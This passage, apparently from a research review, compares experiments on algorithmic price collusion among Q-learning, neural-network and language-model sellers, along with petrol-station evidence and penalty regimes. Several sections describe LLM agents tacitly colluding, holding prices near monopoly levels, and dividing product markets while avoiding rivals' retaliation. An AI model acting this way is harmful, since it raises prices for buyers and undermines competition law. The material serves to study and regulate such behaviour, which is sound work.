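To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until two programs had finished learning and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it went down to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and the cheater typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. With three sellers, the punishments tended to last longer and to be harsher. (Some other programs keep prices high without punishing anyone, and economists dispute whether that counts as collusion.)

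A third seller makes an arrangement harder to learn as well as harder to sustain. The program must track three prices, so its table grows to about 50,000 entries, and with four sellers it has over 750,000. The program still updates only one entry per round. By Calvano and colleagues' formula, random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times with two sellers. At the same settings, it visits each entry about once with three sellers and misses most entries with four.

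When three programs explored for longer, with a lower learning rate, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75, closing roughly half of the gap between two sellers and three. Poor learning may account for more than half of that gap, because the extra exploration offset only part of the growth in the table. Calvano and colleagues give no corresponding figure for four sellers.

The size of the drop also depends on how the algorithms are trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hettich (2021) ran Q-learning in the same market for a fixed million rounds, with every entry in the Q-table starting at zero. The collusion indices were 0.67, 0.30 and 0.27 for two, three and four sellers, so adding a third seller reduced collusion much more than in the earlier experiment.

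Differences between sellers affected these programs less than they affected the students in Horstmann's experiment. When one of two programs had half the other's costs, the index was still 0.76. When an extra seller entered and left the market at random, the index fell further, to below 0.60, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable.

### Programs and people in the same market

Calvano and colleagues thought that collusion fell more slowly among their programs than among people as the number of sellers rose, but the experiments with people used different markets. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested programs and people in the same market. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4 for a product, every seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the cheapest seller served everyone. The competitive benchmark was a price of 1, and the monopoly price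 was 4.

The programs used Q-learning. They trained against each other beforehand and did not keep learning while they played against people. The human sellers played three games, each against new rivals, and every round had a 5 per cent chance of being the last. The table shows average market prices, averaged over all three games for markets that included people.

| Who sets the prices | Two sellers | Three sellers |
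|---|---|---|
| Only people | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Only programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

People became better at colluding with practice. In their last game, the average price was 2.84 with two sellers and 2.40 with three, a difference of 0.44 that was not statistically significant. Among programs, adding a third seller lowered the average price by 1.72. Two programs colluded far more than two experienced people (a collusion index of 0.99 compared with 0.61), but three programs colluded no more than three experienced people (0.42 compared with 0.47).

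The size of the table probably explains little of the fall in prices with a third seller. With only six possible prices, the table has 216 entries for two sellers and 1,296 for three, fewer than Calvano and colleagues' programs needed for two. A more likely cause is that the products were identical, so a seller that undercut its rivals took the whole market, no matter how many rivals it had. At the settings Werner selected, random exploration faded about 60 times more slowly in the two-seller markets, which complicates the comparison, but he reports that prices also fell with a third seller at other settings.

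Prices in the mixed markets depended heavily on the rule that the selected program had learned. The program charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 in nearly all other cases. After any disruption, all the sellers therefore had to charge 1 in the same round before the program would return to 4. Two people facing one program had to work this out at the same time and without talking. Most failed, which is why that market had the lowest prices.

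A single person could also exploit the rule by charging 3 whenever the program went up to 4, and 1 in the punishment round that followed. Against one program, this earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 per round, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two programs, it earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from always charging 4. Cheating is therefore more profitable than always charging 4 only in the group of three. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of people were cheating in this way by the last game, whether they faced one program or two.

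### Neural networks and larger groups

With five sellers and 15 prices, a Q-learning table would need more than 11 million entries. To study larger groups, researchers replace the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the entries from a much smaller set of adjustable weights. Each round also changes the estimates for similar prices, so learning is faster.

Hettich tested neural networks that set prices in markets with up to ten sellers. The collusion index was 0.63 with two sellers, 0.30 with three and below 0.20 with more, and collusion had disappeared by seven sellers at the latest. Bigger networks and longer training made no significant difference. But when the network received only the average, lowest and highest of the last round's prices, the index rose to 0.57 with three sellers, 0.36 with four and 0.27 with five. This is further evidence that collusion falls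 as sellers are added partly because the algorithms have more difficulty learning, a problem that a programmer can reduce unintentionally.

Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024), in *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, used deep Q-networks in the same market and got a very different result for three sellers. The index was 0.96 with two sellers and still close to 1 with three. With four, outcomes varied widely: about 20 per cent of runs ended near the Nash level and about 10 per cent near the monopoly level. With five, most runs ended near the Nash level, and the average index stayed below 0.2 at every combination of learning and exploration settings.

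Hettich's networks learned from random samples of past rounds, while those of Dawid and colleagues learned only from the latest round. When Dawid and colleagues switched to stored rounds, the index was below 0.3 in most markets with four sellers. The training method therefore seems to affect how many sellers it takes for collusion to break down, and a regulator would not normally know which method a firm had used.

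Soft actor-critic, a more recent type of program, can charge any price within a range and explores more where its estimates are uncertain. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found an average index of about 0.30 with two such sellers and 0.25 with three after 50,000 rounds. With four, profits were lower and learning was slower. The gap between two and three sellers is small compared with the variation among individual two-seller runs, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

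The index is also hard to interpret here because sellers choosing prices at random would score about 0.40. Forced price cuts are more informative. They were unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests with two sellers and 30 per cent with three, compared with over 95 per cent for Calvano and colleagues' pairs.

| Programs | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, table | 0.85 | 0.64 (0.75 with more exploration) | 0.56 | – |
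| Werner, table, identical products | 0.99 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Hettich, network sees every price | 0.63 | 0.30 | below 0.20 | below 0.20 |
| Hettich, network sees a summary | above 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Dawid and colleagues, network | 0.96 | close to 1 | widely spread | close to 0 |
| Frick, soft actor-critic | 0.30 | 0.25 | lower | – |

In every row, the index falls or stays about level as the number of sellers rises, so the traditional view that more sellers make collusion harder holds for programs that set prices. Five sellers came close to competing in most of these simulations. Results with three sellers are much less predictable, with indices from 0.25 to nearly 1.

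Programs that set quantities may behave differently. Dawid and colleagues cite Waltman and Kaymak (2008), who found output well below the Nash level for every number of Q-learning sellers from two to six. Each program received data only on its own output and its rivals' combined output, so its Q-table did not grow as sellers were added.

### German petrol stations

It is unclear how closely any of this resembles the software that firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. But Werner cites a survey in which 27 per cent of third-party pricing tools for online sellers were claimed to be self-learning. Werner also cites a report by Alibaba researchers of a pricing program that used a form of Q-learning.

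The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study, which appeared in its final form in 2024. Stations do not announce when they start using pricing software, so the researchers used detailed price records to infer the dates from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences adoption but should not otherwise affect margins.

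Stations with no local rival did not raise their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose only if both adopted them. Frick reports an increase of almost a third in that case, and no significant change when only one station adopted. Werner notes that the 2024 version of the study also reports higher margins in local markets with three stations.

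If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, and some of the inferred dates may be wrong. Higher margins also don't show whether the programs punished price cuts.

The timing doesn't match the simulations either. Margins took a couple of years to rise. The stations changed prices about once an hour, so 850,000 rounds would take 97 years, and even Frick's 50,000 would take nearly six. If the stations used learning programs, those programs had probably done much of their learning beforehand or used a faster method.

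### When several sellers share a supplier

All the simulations treat each seller as a separate decision-maker, but in practice there can be fewer decision-makers than sellers. Hettich added a third seller that matched the lowest price of the previous round, a rule popular on Amazon. The two learning programs reached an index of 0.73, compared with 0.63 when they were alone and 0.30 when the third seller was also learning. A seller that follows a fixed rule does little to make coordination harder, because the others can learn what it will do.

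A common software supplier can further reduce the number of independent competitors. In Germany, according to Assad and colleagues, at least one company advertises its pricing software to several petrol brands. Suppose a town has five stations, three of which buy pricing software from one supplier and two from another. If each supplier set prices to maximise its clients' joint profit, the town would effectively have two competitors. In Dawid and colleagues' simulations, prices were near the monopoly level with two competitors and near the Nash level with five.

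Two stations that share a supplier might buy the same program but let each copy learn separately, as the copies do in most simulations. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 at first, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. A supplier could avoid this drop by training the copies together before installing them at competing stations.

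A station that writes its own pricing program wants to win customers from the station across the road, but a supplier that serves both stations gains little from moving customers between them. Harrington (2022), whom Werner cites, argues that leaving the development of pricing programs to an outside company can in itself affect market outcomes. Cao and Hu (2026) show that a shared AI model can produce prices above the competitive level, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). Hettich wants competition policy to prevent rivals from using the same or similar programs, and his own results give this some support. When he paired a deep Q-network with a slower Q-learning program for 100,000 rounds, the deep Q-network undercut the other program and took most of the profit. After a million rounds, however, the two had learned to collude.

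In rental housing, counting sellers can give a misleading picture of competition. A large city has far more landlords than the five or so sellers at which most simulated pricing programs compete rather than collude. Yet in 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. In a press release cited by *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), the department accused the company of a "scheme that harms millions of American renters". In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement under which the software would stop using rival landlords' current private data to recommend rents. Landlords could still share a supplier under those terms, so assessing competition in a city would require knowing whose software each landlord used and what data went into it, as well as the number of landlords.

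## Language-model sellers in groups of two to six

A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn that high prices are profitable. A language model's training text already includes a great deal about prices and competition, so a firm can put one to work with about a page of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used language models this way as two competing sellers, and several later experiments with larger groups use their set-up.

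Each round, the model receives a message with five parts. The first is an instruction to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. The second gives the unit cost and a price ceiling that the model is advised not to exceed. The third lists both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with the model's own sales and profits. The fourth contains the model's notes to itself from the previous round, in one file for plans and another for insights. The model has no other memory between rounds. The fifth is a request to explain its reasoning, write new notes and name a price. The message does not reveal how demand depends on prices or that the competitor is also a program. The two sellers can communicate only through their prices.

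Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. They did 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of two versions of the instructions. The first version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profit, and the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions. With the first version they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, sellers with the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference seems to come from what the instructions emphasised rather than from missing information.

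The notes affect prices too. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the seller set its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, in a market where the Nash and monopoly prices are 45 cents apart. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

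### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of sellers in the same market. Every seller was a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model that the researchers ran themselves, and was told to maximise profit with a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers did ten runs for each group size. Each run ended when all the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest price for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at most.

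Groups of two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach this point, groups of three took 208 and groups of four took 542. Groups of five never reached it. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22, 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level for two, three, four and five sellers, but they compare every group with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, so these figures understate the price rise in the larger groups. The table recalculates the price rise from the demand formula. The collusion index assumes that every seller charged the average price.

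| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Rise as published | Rise above the correct Nash price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

With the correct benchmarks, five sellers still charged about 15 per cent more than they would have under competition, even though they failed to agree on a price. This figure is probably too low, because it is based on the lowest price in the last round of each run, averaged across runs.

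Collusion fell most when the number of sellers rose from three to four, whereas in most experiments with people it fell most from two to three. The result for three sellers may be partly luck, because their monopoly price is exactly 2.00, a round number that a language model might choose without calculating anything. One seller justified 2.00 partly by saying that it matched what the others were charging. Repeating the experiment with a unit cost of 1.07 instead of 1 would move the monopoly price to a less obvious number and show whether three sellers still find it.

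The number of rounds includes the 100 rounds of stability, so the prices of two sellers had come together by about round 95, and those of four by about round 442. It measures how long sellers take to settle on a price, which can be a competitive one. Two sellers instructed to care only about the current round settled at the Nash price after 159 rounds. The test is also harder for larger groups to pass, because a group of five fails if one seller's price strays, even if the other four hold the monopoly price for hundreds of rounds.

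### When the two sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of sellers that differed in one respect, again with ten runs each. When a patient seller (discount factor 0.95) was paired with one instructed to consider only the current round, the average price was 1.62, compared with 1.80 for two patient sellers. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The most profitable single-round reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so some of the remaining markup probably arose because the impatient seller followed its instructions poorly.

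When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58. In a typical run, that seller kept its price at 1.60. The other tried charging more, got no response, and then settled on undercutting it at 1.55.

A language model never settled on a common price with a Q-learning program that had previously trained against another Q-learning program. The lowest price in the last round averaged 1.51 when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely, but 1.58 is also the average price of the pair with unequal information, which they count as moderately collusive. The Q-learning program might also have performed badly with any new partner, whatever its type, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did at first.

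A difference in model size hardly mattered. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version settled at 1.78, although this took 458 rounds. The larger model kept its price fairly steady from early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to stay close to that price.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, 57 per cent above the Nash price. They describe this as a more extreme version of the earlier result, but 2.31 is far above even the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charge that much, so many buyers leave that the collusion index is only 0.14. With one patient and one impatient seller, the average price was 2.00, which would give an index of 0.96 if both charged it. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one therefore lowered the average price but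 probably raised the sellers' profits.

An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient GPT-5-mini pair's price to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the Nash price. However, a firm would have little reason to add an instruction that eliminates most of its profit.

### Four sellers from four providers

Keppo and colleagues used the same model for every seller when they varied the size of the group. *Who Leads and Who Collects* instead fixes the number of sellers at four and varies the models. It uses the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The market is again the one from Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller sees the last 20 rounds and may write itself a plan and an insight, both up to 40 words long.

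Each of the eleven combinations of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counted as settled if at most five of those rounds contained a price change.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
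| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

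Four Claude sellers usually reached a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds and stayed there. Their index of 0.79 is about twice that of Horstmann's students in four-firm markets where the students set prices.

Four Gemini sellers also settled quickly, but in four of their 20 runs they stayed at 3.00, the price at which they had all opened. This price is so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of its Nash profit. In their notes, the sellers described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that none of them had a reason to leave.

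The DeepSeek average combines runs with two outcomes. In half of the runs, the sellers undercut one another a cent at a time until their prices were close to the Nash price. In the other half, they settled on prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

The GPT sellers' prices did not settle in any run. They drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 runs and fell below cost in two. The sellers' written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the others, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. The index is negative because the sellers earned little, but buyers paid more on average than a cartel would have charged. GPT-5-mini's price of 2.31 in the two-seller market looks like a similar failure.

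### What happens when the models are mixed

Over all the runs, the index averaged 0.31 in markets with a mixture of models and 0.40 in markets where all sellers ran the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A mixture might reduce collusion because sellers that run the same model might predict one another more easily.

The average hides effects in both directions, which depend on each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In the first 30 rounds, both kinds of seller cut their prices about half the time after a rival undercut them. After that they rarely changed their prices, so the market tended to stay at the price levels it had reached.

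Gemini set the highest starting prices and also settled at the highest prices. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers produced an index of 0.73, compared with 0.24 when all four sellers were DeepSeek. Claude started with lower prices and followed its rivals' cuts, so markets with two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached only 0.33, below the average of 0.52 for all-Claude and all-DeepSeek markets. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

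The evidence that any particular mixture of models affects collusion is weak. None of the seven mixing effects remains significant on the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one seller of each model, where collusion was lower than in the uniform markets and the effect remained significant on a second test after the correction. The Gemini and GPT mixture had an index of 0.05 on the first day of the experiment and 0.65 on the second, so its average means little.

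Prices followed a different pattern from profits. In all seven mixtures, the average price was lower than the average for uniform markets of the same models. For example, Gemini sellers charged 2.29 and DeepSeek sellers 1.51 in their uniform markets, an average of 1.90, but the average price was 1.82 when the two were mixed. With one seller of each model, the price was 1.41, compared with an average of 2.08 for the four uniform markets. These comparisons use published averages, without a significance test.

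The index could rise while the price fell because mixing models removed many of the runs in which sellers charged more than the monopoly price, which hurts both buyers and sellers. The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index, yet its buyers were better off than those in the all-Gemini market. A competition authority that judged a mixed market only by the sellers' profits could therefore miss a benefit to buyers.

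The models that kept prices high did not gain the most from them. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller sells about 27 per cent more units than each Gemini seller and earns about 18 per cent more profit. The gap persisted because Gemini seldom responded when undercut once the market had settled. With one seller of each model, however, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

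Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and others profit by charging slightly less. It makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible, because the seller that raised the price may have gained much less than those that undercut it.

Other experiments also suggest that mixing providers is an unreliable safeguard. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of models from different providers in the *Institutional AI* experiments colluded about as much as pairs of the same model when they chose quantities. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes markets with five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers, where mixed-model groups of sellers were not always less prone to collusion than single-model groups. But those sellers could message one another in the basic set-up, so that result is weak evidence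 about tacit collusion.

### Five and six firms of unequal size

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested larger groups under quantity competition in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*. Copies of GPT-4 ran the firms, choosing how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. Each firm saw the market's total output but not what each rival produced.

In nine runs with two equal firms, the average price over the last 50 rounds ranged from about 10 to more than 80 per cent above the Nash price. In three runs with five firms, whose market shares at the Nash level were 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, it was 12 to 32 per cent above. In three runs with six unequal firms, it was at most about 15 per cent above. The highest averages fell as the number of firms rose, but the firms also became unequal, so these runs cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

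Deshpande and Jacobson's percentages cannot be converted into a collusion index. In their market, buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. The firms' joint profit therefore keeps rising as they produce less, so there is no monopoly level to measure against. A price 20 per cent above the Nash level could be a small part of the increase possible through collusion.

The four largest of the five firms produced less than their Nash output, while the smallest produced more and sometimes earned over twice its Nash profit. Deshpande and Jacobson call this free-riding, but an ordinary competitor would also produce more when its rivals cut back. If the four larger firms cut their combined output from 950 units to 800, the smallest firm's most profitable output rises from 50 units to about 118.

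GPT-4 may have held back output deliberately or simply failed to find the best quantity. Deshpande and Jacobson point out that the firms invested close to the best amount, but that amount was easy to find because it was the maximum allowed, which the instructions stated. Their two-firm tests are better evidence that GPT-4 could optimise. GPT-4 found the Nash output in all three runs against a rival that always produced it, and in all three against a rival that made its most profitable reply to the previous round. The instructions also gave each firm its Nash output as the amount it had produced last time, so the firms had to move away from that figure to raise the price.

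High prices seem to have depended on restraint by the largest firms. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest of the five firms with a program that always made the most profitable reply to the previous round, prices moved towards the Nash level. When they replaced the largest two, prices came close to that level, even though language models still ran the other three firms.

### Why four sellers collude slowly in one study and quickly in another

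The price-setting experiments disagree most about groups of four. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, four sellers needed more than 400 rounds to agree on a price, and their index was only 0.57. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four Claude sellers reached an index of 0.79 and usually stopped adjusting their prices within 15 rounds.

Part of the gap in speed arises because the two studies define settled prices differently. Suppose three sellers charge 1.60 and the fourth charges 1.75, and none ever changes its price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* would count this market as settled, but Keppo and colleagues would not, because the highest price is 9 per cent above the lowest. If all four prices drifted up and down together, Keppo and colleagues would count the market as settled and *Who Leads and Who Collects* would not. The difference in definitions cannot explain the gap in the level of collusion,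 because both studies measure that level with the same index.

The choice of model is the most likely explanation. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the index ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 when only the model changed, a wider range than Keppo and colleagues found between three sellers and five. Both studies used a DeepSeek model, but not the same one, and the two models gave different results for four sellers (0.57 and 0.24).

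The instructions also differed. Keppo and colleagues gave their sellers a discount factor and let them reason at length before choosing a price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* told its sellers only to maximise long-run profit, and they did little or no reasoning. Fish and colleagues found that much smaller differences in wording can change prices.

The amount of history each seller sees could also matter. A seller that sees the last 100 rounds can still look back at its early experiments with other prices. One that sees only the last 20 will, after 20 rounds without a price change, see only the current price and might not consider changing it. This would help explain why Claude and Gemini stopped adjusting so early, but neither study varied the length of the history.

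*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the form in which models see past results matters. It compared ways of connecting a language model to a market for identical products. Models that chose a price every round after seeing the full list of past prices, including the rival's, could keep prices high. Other models saw a summary of their own past profits and only occasionally issued a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the price each round. When these models faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full price history makes a shared high price easy to recognise and maintain, whereas with a summary, a failed attempt at a high price pushes later prices down.

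To start settling the disagreement, researchers could run Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek model with the shorter instructions and history of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, and run Claude with the longer ones, both in markets of four. The delay would be due to the set-up if DeepSeek then settled within 30 rounds, and to the model itself if it still took hundreds.

The next step would be to vary the number of sellers from two to six for each of several models, keeping everything else the same. All runs should be the same length, because stopping at the first sign of stability can miss later changes. The researchers should calculate the Nash and monopoly levels separately for each group size and record every seller's price. They should also change the unit cost between runs, so that the monopoly price is not always a round number for the same group size.

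Such an experiment would need more runs than these studies had. The variation in results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* suggests that reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 in the index between two group sizes would take around 20 runs per size for Claude and about 80 for DeepSeek. The experiment should also include a leading model, because the price- and quantity-setting experiments with three or more sellers used small, cheap or old ones. The main evidence on how the number of language-model sellers affects prices comes from 40 runs of a single small model.

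## Language-model agents that divide markets

The language-model sellers described so far each sold one kind of product in a shared market, so they could not divide the market by each taking a different product. In two controlled experiments, sellers had a second product. Lin and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2024 and extended it to newer models in 2025.

In each run, two copies of the same model each ran a firm and chose how much of products A and B to make in each of 50 rounds. In the main setting, one firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each copy saw up to 15 rounds of market data and its own notes. They could not communicate and were not told the number of rounds or each other's profits. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

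Besides the HHI, Lin and colleagues measured the consumer surplus ratio, which is the buyers' surplus divided by their surplus at the Nash level. Complete division at the monopoly price gives a ratio of 0.67.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Many models divided the products, but only a few also held back output enough to hurt buyers. In the GPT-4.1 run that ended in complete division, the ratio was about 0.73. If output was steady and equal for both products, each firm sold about 62.5 units at a price of about 69, which gives a collusion index of 0.99.

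Other pairs divided the products without raising prices. According to *Institutional AI*, the 2024 version of the experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and all ten reported runs with unequal costs ended in division. But the firms often produced more than the monopoly output, and many settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product that costs it less and 5 of the other, 85 units of each product sell at 57.50, below the Nash price of 63.33. The HHI is then 0.89, but the buyers' surplus is 34 per cent higher than at the Nash price, and the firms earn slightly less than ordinary competitors.

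### Division without a cost advantage

With costs of 40 and 50, firms benefit from some specialisation even when they compete, and lower production costs account for three-quarters of what they gain by dividing the products. Runs with smaller cost differences are therefore better evidence of collusion.

In one run with GPT-4.1, costs were 49 and 50, and the result was again what Lin and colleagues call textbook collusion. Under ordinary competition, each firm would have made only 51.5 per cent of the sales of its lower-cost product, and lower costs explain only about a fifth of the gain from division. But a cost difference of 1 can still give each firm a cue for which product to choose.

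That cue disappears when all costs are 50. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with equal costs five times at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random the model's output is) and report that the results differed significantly from the Nash level. Their test resamples blocks of rounds from within a run, so it can show that a particular run was more concentrated than ordinary competition would be, but not how often such runs end in division. Five runs per setting give only a rough idea of that frequency.

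One Claude firm's notes from an equal-cost run suggest that it had a reason to specialise that had little to do with collusion. The firm planned to raise its output of A to as much as 95 units and to consider dropping B unless B's price rose above 50. A price of 50 or less means that at least 100 units of B were on sale, twice the monopoly output, so leaving B would have been a way to stop losing money. The plan for A was also far from collusive, because 95 units would earn about 238 per round even with no rival in that market, compared with 1,250 for 50 units.

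### Why the agents stayed out

Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market after leaving it, although re-entry would have raised their profit in the short run. They infer that the agents understood that the other firm would retaliate.

The GPT-4.1 run with complete division gives this reading some support. Based on my estimate of its output, a firm could have earned about 176 (10 per cent) more in a round by selling 19 units of the other product. The instructions even recommended trying changes of 15 to 20 units after settling on a strategy.

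In other runs, a firm had little reason to return to the product it had dropped, even if it expected no retaliation. One Claude firm sold about 55 units of A at 72.50 while its rival sold 85 units of B and none of A. Re-entering B would have added at most 28 to the Claude firm's profit of nearly 1,800.

The instructions also nudged the agents towards specialising by suggesting that making very little or none of a product might be justified, especially when its cost was high. The agents were also told that making more than 100 units in total would lose money, and one GPT-4.1 agent wrote that this limited how aggressive it could be.

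The agents recorded mixed reasons in their notes. Lin and colleagues cite the same GPT-4.1 agent as one that stayed in its own market to prevent retaliation. It did plan to watch for retaliation, but its main complaint about the other product was a thin profit margin. A Claude agent considered returning to a market it had left, because its rival had cut output there. Lin and colleagues describe this as competitive behaviour.

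Fairness is another possible motive. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that reasoning about fairness was central when language models cooperated in a quantity-setting market and a network game. One product each is an obvious fair split, so two agents might keep to it even without a threat of retaliation. Lin and colleagues never forced a firm back into a market it had left, so they did not observe how the other firm would respond.

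### A written ban and outside penalties

*Institutional AI* used the same two-product market to compare ways of preventing market division. It paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

The first regime had no rule against collusion. Under the second, the instructions prohibited colluding, restricting output, and specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors. They also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored.

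Under the third, a separate program checked quantities and market shares and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. A firm could regain good standing by spreading its production over both products.

The study scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the HHI and the firms' specialisation exceeded their Nash levels. The HHI figures below are converted from the published averages.

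| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Outside penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with a score of 4 ("severe") | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average HHI (Nash level 0.54) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Joint profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Outside penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. Under the ban, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Each average comes from 15 runs, so either change could be partly due to chance.

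In theory, a penalty deters division if its expected cost at least equals the gain from dividing. Complete division at the monopoly price earns each firm a profit of 1,800 per round, 356 more than at the Nash level. A fine of 35 per cent of that profit is 630, so it removes the gain if it applies in at least 57 per cent of rounds. A fine of the full profit needs to apply in only 20 per cent of rounds.

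The threat of penalties was seldom enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms also received a notice every round telling them to diversify, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated advice. A regime with the notices but no fines would help separate the two.

The scores fell partly because the program penalised the same features that they measured. The average HHI ended just below 0.65, the level a firm's market had to reach before the firm could recover its standing. Individual runs varied widely, so the average doesn't show that firms were aiming for that threshold.

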